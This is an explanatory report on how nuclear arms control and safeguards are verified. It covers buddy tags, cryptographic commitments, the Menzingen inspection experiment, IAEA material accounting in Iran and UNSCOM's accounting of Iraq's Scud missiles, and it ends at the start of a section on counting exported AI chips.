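Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, proposed a way around that objection in 1991, according to *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015). Their "buddy tag" stays near the warhead without touching it. Sandia and Princeton University later returned to the idea in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*. The tag is a sealed box that reveals any tampering and contains a motion detector. As with Fetter and Garwin's tags, any untagged weapon is a violation.

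Suppose a treaty allows 100 warheads, and the owner keeps them at ten declared sites. A system of buddy tags could work like this:

1. The owner receives exactly 100 tags, which it cannot copy.
2. It keeps one tag near each warhead and moves the two together.
3. The inspecting country announces a visit to one site at short notice. From then on, nobody may move a tag or a warhead into or out of that site.
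4. At the site, the owner must promptly produce one tag for every warhead there.
5. The inspectors check that the tags are genuine and that the motion detectors have recorded no movement since the announcement.

If the inspectors find 13 warheads and 13 tags, the site passes. They learn how many warheads it holds, but not how the owner has divided the others among the remaining nine sites. The motion detector is meant to stop the owner from rushing spare tags to the site after the announcement.

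Now suppose that the owner secretly has 110 warheads. However it arranges them, it is ten tags short overall, so at least one site must have more warheads than tags. Its best choice is to put all ten extra warheads in the same place:

| Location of the ten extra warheads | Chance of discovery, one random site | Three different sites | All ten declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each declared site | 100% | 100% | 100% |
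| Two at each of five declared sites | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| All at one declared site | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| All at a hidden eleventh site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The third column assumes that the owner doesn't rearrange its warheads between visits.)

Inspecting the declared sites does not reveal the hidden site in the last row. The ten declared sites have 100 warheads and 100 tags in total, so they pass every inspection, however many there are. Inspectors have to find the eleventh site through satellites, informants or luck, and then get permission to enter it. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 20 suspicious places and the treaty allowed two challenge inspections a year, the chance of visiting the right one would be 10% a year.

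If tags were fixed to the containers, hidden warheads could be discovered whenever they came to an ordinary depot for servicing. Buddy tags weaken this protection because any warhead can stand beside any tag. The owner could swap five legal warheads at a declared site for five hidden ones from the tunnel, leaving the tags in place. Satellites might detect the trucks, but an inspector who arrived the next day would find nothing wrong because the site would still have as many warheads as tags.

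The system also depends on inspectors recognising every warhead at the site. An owner could hide an untagged warhead in a crate labelled as a spare generator, so inspectors need a way to show that such a crate contains no warhead.

### Confirming that there is no warhead

An object that isn't a weapon has no weapon secrets, so its owner can usually let inspectors examine it more closely. New START's radiation check on decoys and ballast relied on this. The test detects neutrons, which plutonium emits in large numbers. It doesn't detect a weapon made only with uranium, or one inside a container with enough shielding.

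Podvig proposes an agreement based on verifying that weapons are absent from certain sites. Russia stores its non-strategic warheads at 12 large national depots and about 35 smaller sites near military bases. The United States keeps its non-strategic bombs in Europe in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, at six air bases by most accounts. Both countries would move these weapons to central depots, away from the aircraft and missiles that could deliver them, and inspectors would visit only the emptied sites. Neither country would have to disclose how many weapons it had or let anyone near them.

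This approach checks that warheads are absent from particular sites, but does not establish how many exist in total. It also leaves the weapons intact, so an owner could bring them back, though Podvig argues that doing so would be a deliberate and highly visible step.

The main assumption is that governments look after their nuclear weapons responsibly and keep them in proper storage. Inspectors would then need to check only a few dozen known places. The assumption is reasonable for years of routine storage, but less so for the two days around an inspection. Podvig estimates that an owner would have 24 to 48 hours' warning before it had to stop movements at the chosen site. Russia's nuclear custodians can apparently keep warheads outside a depot for days and perhaps weeks. An owner could therefore truck its warheads away before the inspection and return them after the inspectors leave.

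Podvig replies that removing every weapon from a site would take several vehicles and a security escort, which satellites might see. The owner would know roughly when military satellites were overhead, but not which commercial satellites the other side had hired. Under New START, Russia is known to have driven mobile missiles out of their base after hearing that inspectors were coming. This didn't break the treaty, but it affected Washington's view of how committed Russia was to arms control.

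### Cryptographic commitments

The fourth method lets a country hand over its full list of warheads before it is ready to reveal the contents. It relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone with the text can calculate the string, but it is infeasible to recover the text from the string or find another text that produces the same string.

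For each warhead, the owner writes an entry such as "number 0417, site 6, in storage". It adds a long random number *r* and calculates:

commitment = hash(entry, *r*)

The owner gives the rival 100 of these strings, one for each warhead, and keeps the entries and random numbers secret. Later the rival chooses a string, say the 57th, and the owner reveals that entry and its random number. The rival then repeats the calculation. If the result matches the string, the owner must have written the entry before it knew which one the rival would choose. Inspectors can then go to site 6 and look for warhead 0417.

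Each entry includes a long random number to prevent guessing. Without it, if warhead numbers had four digits and there were ten sites, only 100,000 entries would be possible for warheads in storage. A laptop could calculate the strings for all of them almost instantly and check which were on the list. The random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

If the rival picks an entry from the list, the owner has to show that warhead, which reveals whether any declared warheads are missing. If the rival picks a site, the owner has to open an entry for every warhead there, which reveals whether there are any undeclared warheads. The second test matters more under a ceiling. The owner would also have to replace the string for each warhead that changed location or status.

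*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) developed cryptographic escrow for warhead declarations because most countries were reluctant to make them openly. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied it to the possible disarmament of North Korea. North Korea would commit to a full declaration at the start and open it in stages as negotiations advanced. If talks collapsed after the second of ten stages, most of the declaration, which a rival could use as a target list, would still be secret. The rival would still benefit because North Korea could no longer rewrite the remaining entries to fit whatever foreign intelligence had found in the meantime.

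*Zero-knowledge proofs* let the owner prove a statement about the list, such as that it contains no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, without opening any entry. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with commitments in a system for tracking warheads, including non-strategic ones, without intrusive inspections. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) demonstrated a basic version of its own Warhead Tracking System in December 2022, with US State Department funding. Its later report, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024), also considers how quantum computers would affect this approach, which is a practical concern because a list handed over today would have to stay secret for decades.

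Cryptography can prove that a list obeys the treaty, but not that the list is accurate. Someone has to compare at least some entries with real objects, so cryptography can reduce the number of intrusive visits but can't replace them all. A hidden eleventh site would also defeat this method unless someone found a warhead there that wasn't on the list, which would be clear evidence of cheating.

### Dismantlement exercises and LETTERPRESS

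Governments have tested parts of these methods with dummy weapons and volunteers playing hosts and inspectors. The United Kingdom and Norway held an exercise in Norway in June 2009 on *managed access*, in which the host controls what visitors can see during their checks. The United States and the United Kingdom followed with a warhead dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. Good equipment is of limited use if inspectors suspect the host of tricking them, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted.

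LETTERPRESS was an October 2017 exercise in checking declarations of warheads. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden (the Quad) ran it at Royal Air Force Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). The British government called it the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament, in a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. Norway and Sweden have no nuclear weapons, so their inspectors had to be able to check the declarations without learning how to build a warhead.

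The exercise used realistic buildings and stand-in treaty items that revealed no weapon secrets. Heidi Smartt, of Sandia, listed seals, tags and similar equipment that the teams could use to track the items. The Quad (2018) told other governments the following April that the players had also tried ways to confirm that the site declaration was complete.

Podvig cites the Quad's later report on the lessons of LETTERPRESS among many proposals that favour simple neutron detection because it is easy to use. The Quad then set up two further study programmes, one on verification strategies and one on technologies. LETTERPRESS tested whether inspectors from several countries could work through a declaration at one cooperative base, so it could not test how they would find a base the host had not declared.

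A larger group of 25 countries, led by the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation, also practised dismantlement in 2019 and 2022. The initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes the exercises as a way to bring policy and technical experts together.

### The Menzingen experiment

On 8 March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research tested Podvig's idea at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The site was about 600 metres by 400 metres, with 16 launch pads and 32 bunkers. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed. The inspectors had to confirm that the site had no nuclear weapons. It had none, though the organisers had put radioactive sources in some of the containers to test the detectors.

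The hosts supplied a map that labelled buildings suitable for storing warheads as "objects of verification" and those they declared unsuitable as "auxiliary". Inspectors could choose two objects of verification to enter, but they needed the hosts' permission to enter any auxiliary building.

This division worked badly. The inspectors walked around the site and found several structures that were not on the map, including a bunker that looked identical to the declared storage bunkers. The hosts said it was part of the launch control system and refused to open it. The inspectors measured the door, photographed it with an instant camera and recorded a formal challenge. They also concluded that a row of "auxiliary" garages could have held warheads. Podvig recommends dropping the division and letting inspectors choose any building, with sensitive equipment covered.

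Simple checks on individual objects worked surprisingly well. One inspector partly lifted a pallet holding a long plastic container and judged that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, which suggested the container held no warhead. A host tapped the container, and it sounded hollow. In another bunker, the hosts pushed in the sides of a tarpaulin to show that a bomb could not fit underneath.

The radiation measurements were harder. For the neutron test, inspectors first measured the natural background, *B*, and then set the alarm at *B* + 4√*B*. They counted 13 neutrons in 150 seconds outside the bunkers, which put the alarm level at 28 after rounding up. The gamma-ray test used a more complicated procedure that also checked for shielding, and its readings below are counts above the background:

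| Bunker | What the container held | Test | Alarm level | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Nothing | Neutrons | 28 | 45 | False alarm |
| 202 | Neutron source | Neutrons | 28 | 4,485 | Correct alarm |
| 204 | Nothing | Gamma rays, plutonium range | 146 | 130 | Correct, but close to a false alarm |
| 205 | Depleted uranium | Gamma rays, uranium range | 52 | 1,744 | Correct alarm |

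The false alarm in bunker 201 almost certainly came from neutrons leaking through from the source next door. The reading there fell to 1.5 after the organisers removed the sources. Because of the alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site, although there were none.

The same readings also point to an error in the opposite direction. The true background inside the bunker was almost ten times lower than outside, where the inspectors had set the alarm level. Using the inside background would have given an alarm level of about 8 instead of 28, so the test was less sensitive than it should have been. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023) describe the measurements in a separate paper, *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*. In their chapter of the main report, they say that moving the containers as needed would avoid these problems entirely. Inspectors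 could then measure the background in the same spot with the container absent.

A dishonest host could exploit the background measurement by hiding a source nearby. If the source raised the background to 1,000 counts, the alarm level would rise to 1,127. The host could then remove the source, and a weapon that gave a reading of 1,100 would pass.

The organisers also tried to watch the site by satellite during the 44 hours between the announcement of the inspection and the inspectors' arrival. They approached six commercial companies. Two could take images at suitable times, and they took four in that period. Clouds covered the site in the days before the inspection, which made ordinary photographs unreliable, but radar works through cloud. One radar image, recorded in ten seconds, appeared to show a vehicle moving near a building that the inspectors later challenged. This was a useful clue,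 but a truck could easily have come and gone unseen between images.

Podvig argues that inspections rarely catch violations directly, and that a host's unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of cheating. Menzingen shows that this sign can be hard to interpret. The hosts refused access because their script required them to protect sensitive equipment, but to the inspectors this looked the same as hiding a warhead. Opening every building, with the equipment covered, would remove some innocent reasons for refusing.

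### Verification without a treaty

New START was still formally in force during the experiment. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes the challenges since the treaty's expiry as unprecedented and offers advice to future negotiators. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) explores "demonstrative verification", in which countries would show that they are acting with restraint even though no treaty requires it.

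This approach is better suited to showing that a site has no warheads than to counting warheads. Russia could, for example, open the bunkers at an emptied base in Kaliningrad to foreign visitors without revealing how many warheads it had or where they had gone. The demonstration would be more convincing if the other side, rather than Russia, chose the base at short notice from a list of all the sites.

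## Stocks that inspectors lost track of in Iran and Iraq

Warheads are separate objects, so inspectors who can recognise one can count them. Much of the material in civil nuclear plants is powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. The IAEA's system for doing this depends on regular visits, and in June 2025 those visits stopped at Iran's enrichment plants. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s instead had to account for missiles that Iraq said its army had already destroyed without witnesses.

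### How the IAEA keeps accounts

The IAEA divides plants into *material balance areas*, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and periodically measure what is inside. A fuel factory might have one area for incoming material, one for the workshop and one for finished fuel.

When material enters or leaves an area, the operator records it. The state then sends the IAEA an *inventory change report* within 30 days of the end of that month. About once a year the operator takes a *physical inventory*. It stops or slows production, cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures everything in the area, and inspectors check a random sample of the results. The accounts then give a figure called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

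MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive MUF means that less material is present than the records imply. In a workshop the figure is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes or settles in air ducts, and no measurement is exact.

Suppose a plant that processes plutonium reports these figures for one year:

| | Amount (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
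| Opening stock | 400 | 1.2 |
| Receipts | 250 | 1.0 |
| Shipments | 230 | 0.9 |
| Closing stock | 415 | 1.2 |
| MUF | 5 | 2.2 |

The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.2² + 1.0² + 0.9² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.2

The missing 5 kg is about 2.3 standard errors. An honest plant with this equipment would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 50 balances. A common threshold for significance is three standard errors, here 6.5 kg, which an honest plant would exceed about once in 370 balances. The 5 kg gap falls below this threshold, though inspectors would probably ask about it. If the closing stock had been 412 kg, the gap would have been 8 kg, or 3.7 standard errors, and measurement error would have been an unlikely explanation.

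The test also misses real losses. Errors in the other direction would keep the MUF below the threshold about one time in four if a thief took 8 kg, and about three times in four if the thief took 5 kg.

Large plants are harder to check because the errors grow with the amount of material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives an expected error of about 1% for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which extract it from used fuel. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard error would be about 80 kg. The threshold would be about 240 kg, enough for 30 bombs, so inspectors at such plants can't rely on a yearly balance alone.

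Someone who takes 8 kg can also make the MUF zero by overstating the closing stock by the same amount, so inspectors measure some containers themselves and compare the results with the operator's. They also track the running total of the MUF over several years. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a gap of 2 kg in the same direction every year suggests steady theft or a badly calibrated scale.

### How much matters, and how soon

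The IAEA calls the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb a *significant quantity*. It also sets a *timeliness goal*, the time within which inspectors should be able to detect the loss of that amount. The goal is shortest for material that a country could turn into a weapon fastest:

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
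| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unused in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the natural 0.7%.

Taking a full inventory every month would halt work at a plant, so between inventories inspectors rely on seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge. If they measure a cylinder of enriched uranium in May and find its seal and the vault camera's pictures in order in June, the May measurement is still valid. If only the camera has failed, the intact seal may be enough. If both have failed, the inspectors have to measure the cylinder again.

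Inspectors can restore the record with a new measurement only if the cylinder is still there, and no measurement can show how many machine parts a workshop made and sent elsewhere while nobody was watching.

### One gap, three explanations

Even a gap too big to be a measurement error has several possible causes. Suppose a depot's books show 100 missiles and inspectors find 98. The owner may have hidden two, a clerk may have recorded 100 when only 98 arrived, or a crew may have destroyed two faulty missiles without reporting it. The equation gives a difference of two in every case, so inspectors need other evidence to identify the cause. The same ambiguity arises when a company's count of exported AI chips is lower than expected.

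### Iran's centrifuges after February 2021

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, the IAEA monitored the equipment that made two important parts, the spinning tubes (rotors) and their flexible joints (bellows). The aim was to count centrifuges from the time their parts were made, so that Iran could not build a secret plant from unrecorded machines.

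The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. Some cameras continued to run, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA concluded that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

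In the bookkeeping equation, the agency had a figure for the opening stock but no longer knew the arrivals. If the workshops could make up to 100 rotors a month (an invented figure), the uncertainty would grow by 100 rotors every month, and by June 2025, after 52 months, Iran might have made anywhere from none to 5,200 new ones. Inspectors could still count the machines in the three declared enrichment plants, more than 20,000 in total, but that count did not cover any machines in a warehouse or a tunnel.

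If Iran gave inspectors full access, they could set a new baseline by counting every centrifuge it showed them, but they would have no independent figure to compare with the total. Purchase records for special steel or carbon fibre might narrow the range of possible totals, if Iran had kept the records and agreed to hand them over.

### The uranium after June 2025

Inspectors kept regular access to the enriched uranium itself for four more years. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that morning, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States attacked three of the facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

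The agency later estimated the stock as it stood when the attacks began:

| Uranium | Estimate for 13 June 2025 (kg) | Change since mid-May (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas compound, enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Gas compound, enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Gas compound, enriched up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Gas compound, enriched up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |
| Other forms | 834.4 | 0 |
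| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 |

(The compound is uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when heated. The weights are for the uranium alone, and the changes don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The agency calculated these book figures from its last full figures (for 17 May), Iran's reports, inspectors' checks up to 12 June and what the plants would have produced at their usual rate. According to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The other 8 kg, about 2%, is an estimate.

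The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The stock enriched to 5% is nearly 14 times as heavy but amounts to only about four significant quantities, and Iran would need to do much more work to turn it into weapons material.

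### What may have moved

Bombs dropped in the attacks may have burst some cylinders and buried others, and no inspector was there to see which. Ordinary accounting doesn't cover this situation.

Iran may also have moved uranium before or after the strikes. On 13 June 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded plant, but Iran made no declaration. The 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 650 kg as hexafluoride, which is light enough for a single lorry.

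Iran had kept uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and asked to check the material inside. Iran answered only that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. The vehicles could have been removing cylinders of hexafluoride, clearing rubble or blocking the entrance against another strike, which are hard to tell apart in satellite pictures.

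Grossi has suggested that most of the stock stayed where it was. In March 2026 he said the agency believed much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In June he described this as the "widespread impression", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). He may well be right, but an impression is not a count, and the agency doesn't treat it as one in its reports.

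### The position in November 2026

The IAEA's access shrank further during 2026. Iran had allowed visits to some undamaged sites in late 2025 under an agreement reached in Cairo, but declared it over that November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later President Trump announced that the memorandum was over. These details come from an abridged text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 that the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

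The agency's knowledge now varies widely from one item to another:

| Item | Last basis for a count | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel at the Bushehr power plant | Inspections in September and October 2026 | Checked |
| 432.9 kg enriched to 60% | Verified before the attacks | Location and condition unknown |
| 8 kg enriched to 60% | Estimated from past production | Never verified |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched hexafluoride | Estimated from declarations, checks and past production | Location unknown |
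| More than 20,000 centrifuges in three plants | Visits in May and June 2025 | Number that survived unknown |
| Other centrifuges and parts | Access to workshops until February 2021 | Record permanently lost |
| The new Isfahan enrichment plant | None | Exact location unknown |

Uranium enriched to 60% should be checked monthly, so by November the agency had missed 17 checks. It wrote that it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material" (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). This is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted something. The agency can't calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) because it has no figure for the closing stock.

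Iran argues that it can't safely allow normal inspections while the United States threatens more attacks. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and condition of the material after an event such as an attack. That report would show two governments that had bombed the tunnels where to strike next. The agency replies that a country may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances, and that the Cairo agreement had taken Iran's concerns into account. Both arguments have some merit, but Iran has also refused access to the Tehran research reactor, which the agency lists as undamaged.

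With inspectors shut out, the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information. Informants could reveal where the cylinders went, but a false tip could start a search elsewhere for uranium that is still under the rubble.

### Iraq's 819 Scuds

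Inspectors in Iraq started with a figure for the weapons the country had owned but had seen little of what happened to them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and destroy them under supervision. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the inspections.

Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union and converted many to fly farther. In 1991 it presented 48 for destruction and hid the other 85, nearly two-thirds of the missiles it still had. In March 1992 it admitted withholding weapons and claimed that it had since destroyed them without telling the inspectors.

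UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) gives the full balance:

| What happened, according to Iraq | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq War, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some tests |
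| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and engine remains |
| Total | 819 | |

The numbers add up exactly, but inspectors had seen only 48 missiles destroyed, or 6% of the total. Iraq had supplied the figures for the other 771, so it could have chosen figures that added up regardless of what had happened to those missiles.

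### Records, fragments and interviews

UNSCOM's inspectors first confirmed the total number of missiles supplied to Iraq. The Soviet supplier gave them its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. The serial numbers let them check individual missiles as well as totals. The inspectors heard reports of other suppliers but found no evidence of any.

Inspectors learned much more after August 1995, when Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it said he had kept at his chicken farm. The documents showed that Iraq had misled the inspectors for four years, and UNSCOM had to revise earlier favourable conclusions that it had based largely on Iraq's word.

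In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains of the 85 secretly destroyed missiles. With laboratory analysis, they identified pieces of engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that Iraq had accounted for 817 of the 819 imported missiles.

The inspectors also interviewed Iraqi officials and compared their statements with physical evidence and overhead images. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* describes a site at Taji where Iraq said it had hidden 30 warheads in five pits, then dug up and destroyed them all by 17 July 1991. Images showed people still digging and removing things there after 12 August. Iraq also changed its account of its imported mobile launchers twice. It first said several had been lost in the Iran–Iraq War, then that its own forces had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. After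 UNSCOM challenged this, Iraq changed the claimed destruction date for five of them to October.

These contradictions proved that parts of Iraq's account were false, but they didn't show what had happened. People might have been digging at Taji in August to move warheads that Iraq meant to keep, or to destroy warheads later than Iraq admitted.

The opening stock could be wrong too. In July 1998 inspectors found a document on Iraq's use of chemical bombs in the 1980s, but an Iraqi official took it back from the chief inspector. By UNSCOM's reading of the document's figures, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. Wartime documents can be incomplete, but if the figures were right, as many as 6,000 more bombs could have remained in 1991, and every later balance would have started from the wrong number.

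### What was still open in 2003

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002 and reviewed the open questions the following March. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) covers these gaps, among others:

| Item | Iraq's explanation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 warheads | Destroyed in secret | Inspectors found no remains |
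| More than 500 tonnes of missile propellant | Destroyed in secret | Iraq did not produce two diaries that covered the destruction |
| Seven Iraqi-made engines | Made for training, then destroyed | Inspectors found no remains |
| 14 imported Scuds | Used as targets in a missile-defence project | Some documents, but few independent records of launches |
| One 50-tonne trailer for a launcher | Stolen | Nobody could find it |

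The 14 Scuds were among the 817 missiles that Iraq had supposedly accounted for. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used valuable weapons for target practice and would not rule out that it had kept some. If the target-practice entry was false, Iraq could have kept up to 14 missiles even though the accounts showed almost no gap.

Fifty warheads and 500 tonnes of propellant were missing from the debris. They would have been of little use without missiles, which suggested that Iraq might have kept a small missile force. Iraq argued that the propellant would have gone bad by then, but UNMOVIC judged that it would still work.

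In early 2003 Iraq offered to dig up the destruction sites with the inspectors and named eight people who it said had transported and destroyed the warheads. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the material when its inspectors left in mid-March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

American intelligence agencies had by then estimated that Iraq kept "up to a few dozen" Scud-type missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee later called the assessment reasonable on the information it had seen, according to excerpts from its report published by OnTheIssues. The estimate was several times higher than the two imported missiles and seven engines that inspectors could not account for, though the 14 supposed targets and some undetected production might have made up the difference.

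### Who has to explain a gap?

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors to check what it disclosed. Iraq also controlled most of the evidence, so it would have benefited from destroying records if the inspectors had to prove that weapons remained.

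This argument is strong against a government that has already hidden two-thirds of its missiles. But a government may really have destroyed both the weapons and the records, and then it has no way to prove it. Iraq was in that position for at least some items because of its secrecy in 1991. More cooperation in 2003 could produce witnesses and scrap metal, but it could not make up for the lack of supervision when the items were destroyed.

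A government's refusal to cooperate with inspectors is also imperfect evidence that it is hiding weapons. The Project on Defense Alternatives notes that Iraq's leaders thought the sanctions were aimed at the regime as well as its weapons, and that, according to reputable reports, inspection findings reached foreign intelligence agencies. A government in that position might obstruct inspectors to protect its leaders, even if it had no missiles left.

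### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, could go anywhere in the country and question captured officials. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) reports no evidence that Iraq kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. The team followed up several tips about hiding places and found no missiles.

Officials' memories still conflicted. Two who should have known, including the former commander of the missile forces, said Iraq had kept two missiles to copy their design and destroyed them by the end of 1991. The head of the weapons industry believed Iraq still had two to four, but only because Saddam Hussein's son Qusay had seemed irritated when pressed about the missile accounts.

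The team also recovered an Iraqi document that listed all 819 missiles by serial number. Its accounts settled the fate of 816 and tried to explain the other three, as the Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes:

- Missile 853667 was probably a case of mixed-up engines. The records showed that another engine, 878426, had flown in a test in December 1990. Inspectors' excavations turned up pieces of that engine, and analysis showed that it had never fired. Technicians had apparently replaced it with the engine from 853667 before the test.
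- Part of missile 853648 turned up in the debris in 1992 under a different number. When people looked for it again in 1996, it had gone.
- Missile 866417 may have been the source of a nozzle found in 1992 with a partly illegible number. The two likeliest readings matched no missile that Iraq had ever received. The nozzle had also disappeared by 1996.

The Survey Group considered the last two missiles still not fully accounted for. They may be the same two whose engines UNSCOM could not find. If so, the evidence was in the debris in 1992, but nobody kept track of it for the next four years, and inspectors lost continuity of knowledge of scrap metal just as they can with uranium.

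The recovered documents also help explain why Iraq's official account kept changing. Officials had apparently based the declaration of secretly destroyed missiles on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen the missiles or claimed to have, without matching serial numbers. Some errors that looked like lies may have come from bad memories, though Iraq also told many lies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* summarises an interim finding that Iraq had secretly kept the ability to make Scud propellant until at least the end of 2001, and that scientists said officials had told them to hide it from the UN.

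The inspectors' count proved more accurate than the intelligence estimate. UNMOVIC noted in a review (United Nations, 2006) that the Survey Group's two unexplained missiles agree with UNSCOM's 1997 figure of 817. It also blamed the secret destruction for prolonging the inspections and removing evidence that could have settled the other questions.

### What could settle Iran's account

If inspectors return to Isfahan, they will have one advantage over UNSCOM because they verified almost all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium shortly before losing access. They could compare each cylinder's number, seal and weight with records from 2025. If none were missing, they could account for that uranium in a few weeks.

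Suppose instead that inspectors recover 380 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 60.9 kg would contain about 37 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 significant quantities. Bombs might have burst some of the cylinders, or Iran might have driven a few away. The 8 kg that inspectors never verified might also have been an overestimate, but that would explain only a small part of the gap.

Physical evidence could help separate these explanations. A burst cylinder leaves metal fragments, and leaking hexafluoride reacts with moist air and leaves uranium deposits. Samples could show that a leak happened, but perhaps not whether it released 20 kg or 60 kg. If inspectors found neither fragments nor deposits, removal would become more likely. They would then want dated satellite images, transport records and separate interviews with people who had worked in the tunnels.

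## Warehouse counts of exported AI chips

Inspectors in Iraq used the Soviet supplier's delivery records to learn how many Scuds to look for. A count of exported AI chips starts from similar records, mainly sales lists and customs forms. No treaty limits the number of AI chips a country may own. Existing counts support American export controls and are meant to show whether chips sold in one country are still there.

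### Chips, servers and racks

The AI chips, or accelerators, in the cases below are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Several GPUs usually sit together on a board inside a server, and a rack holds many servers. A GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

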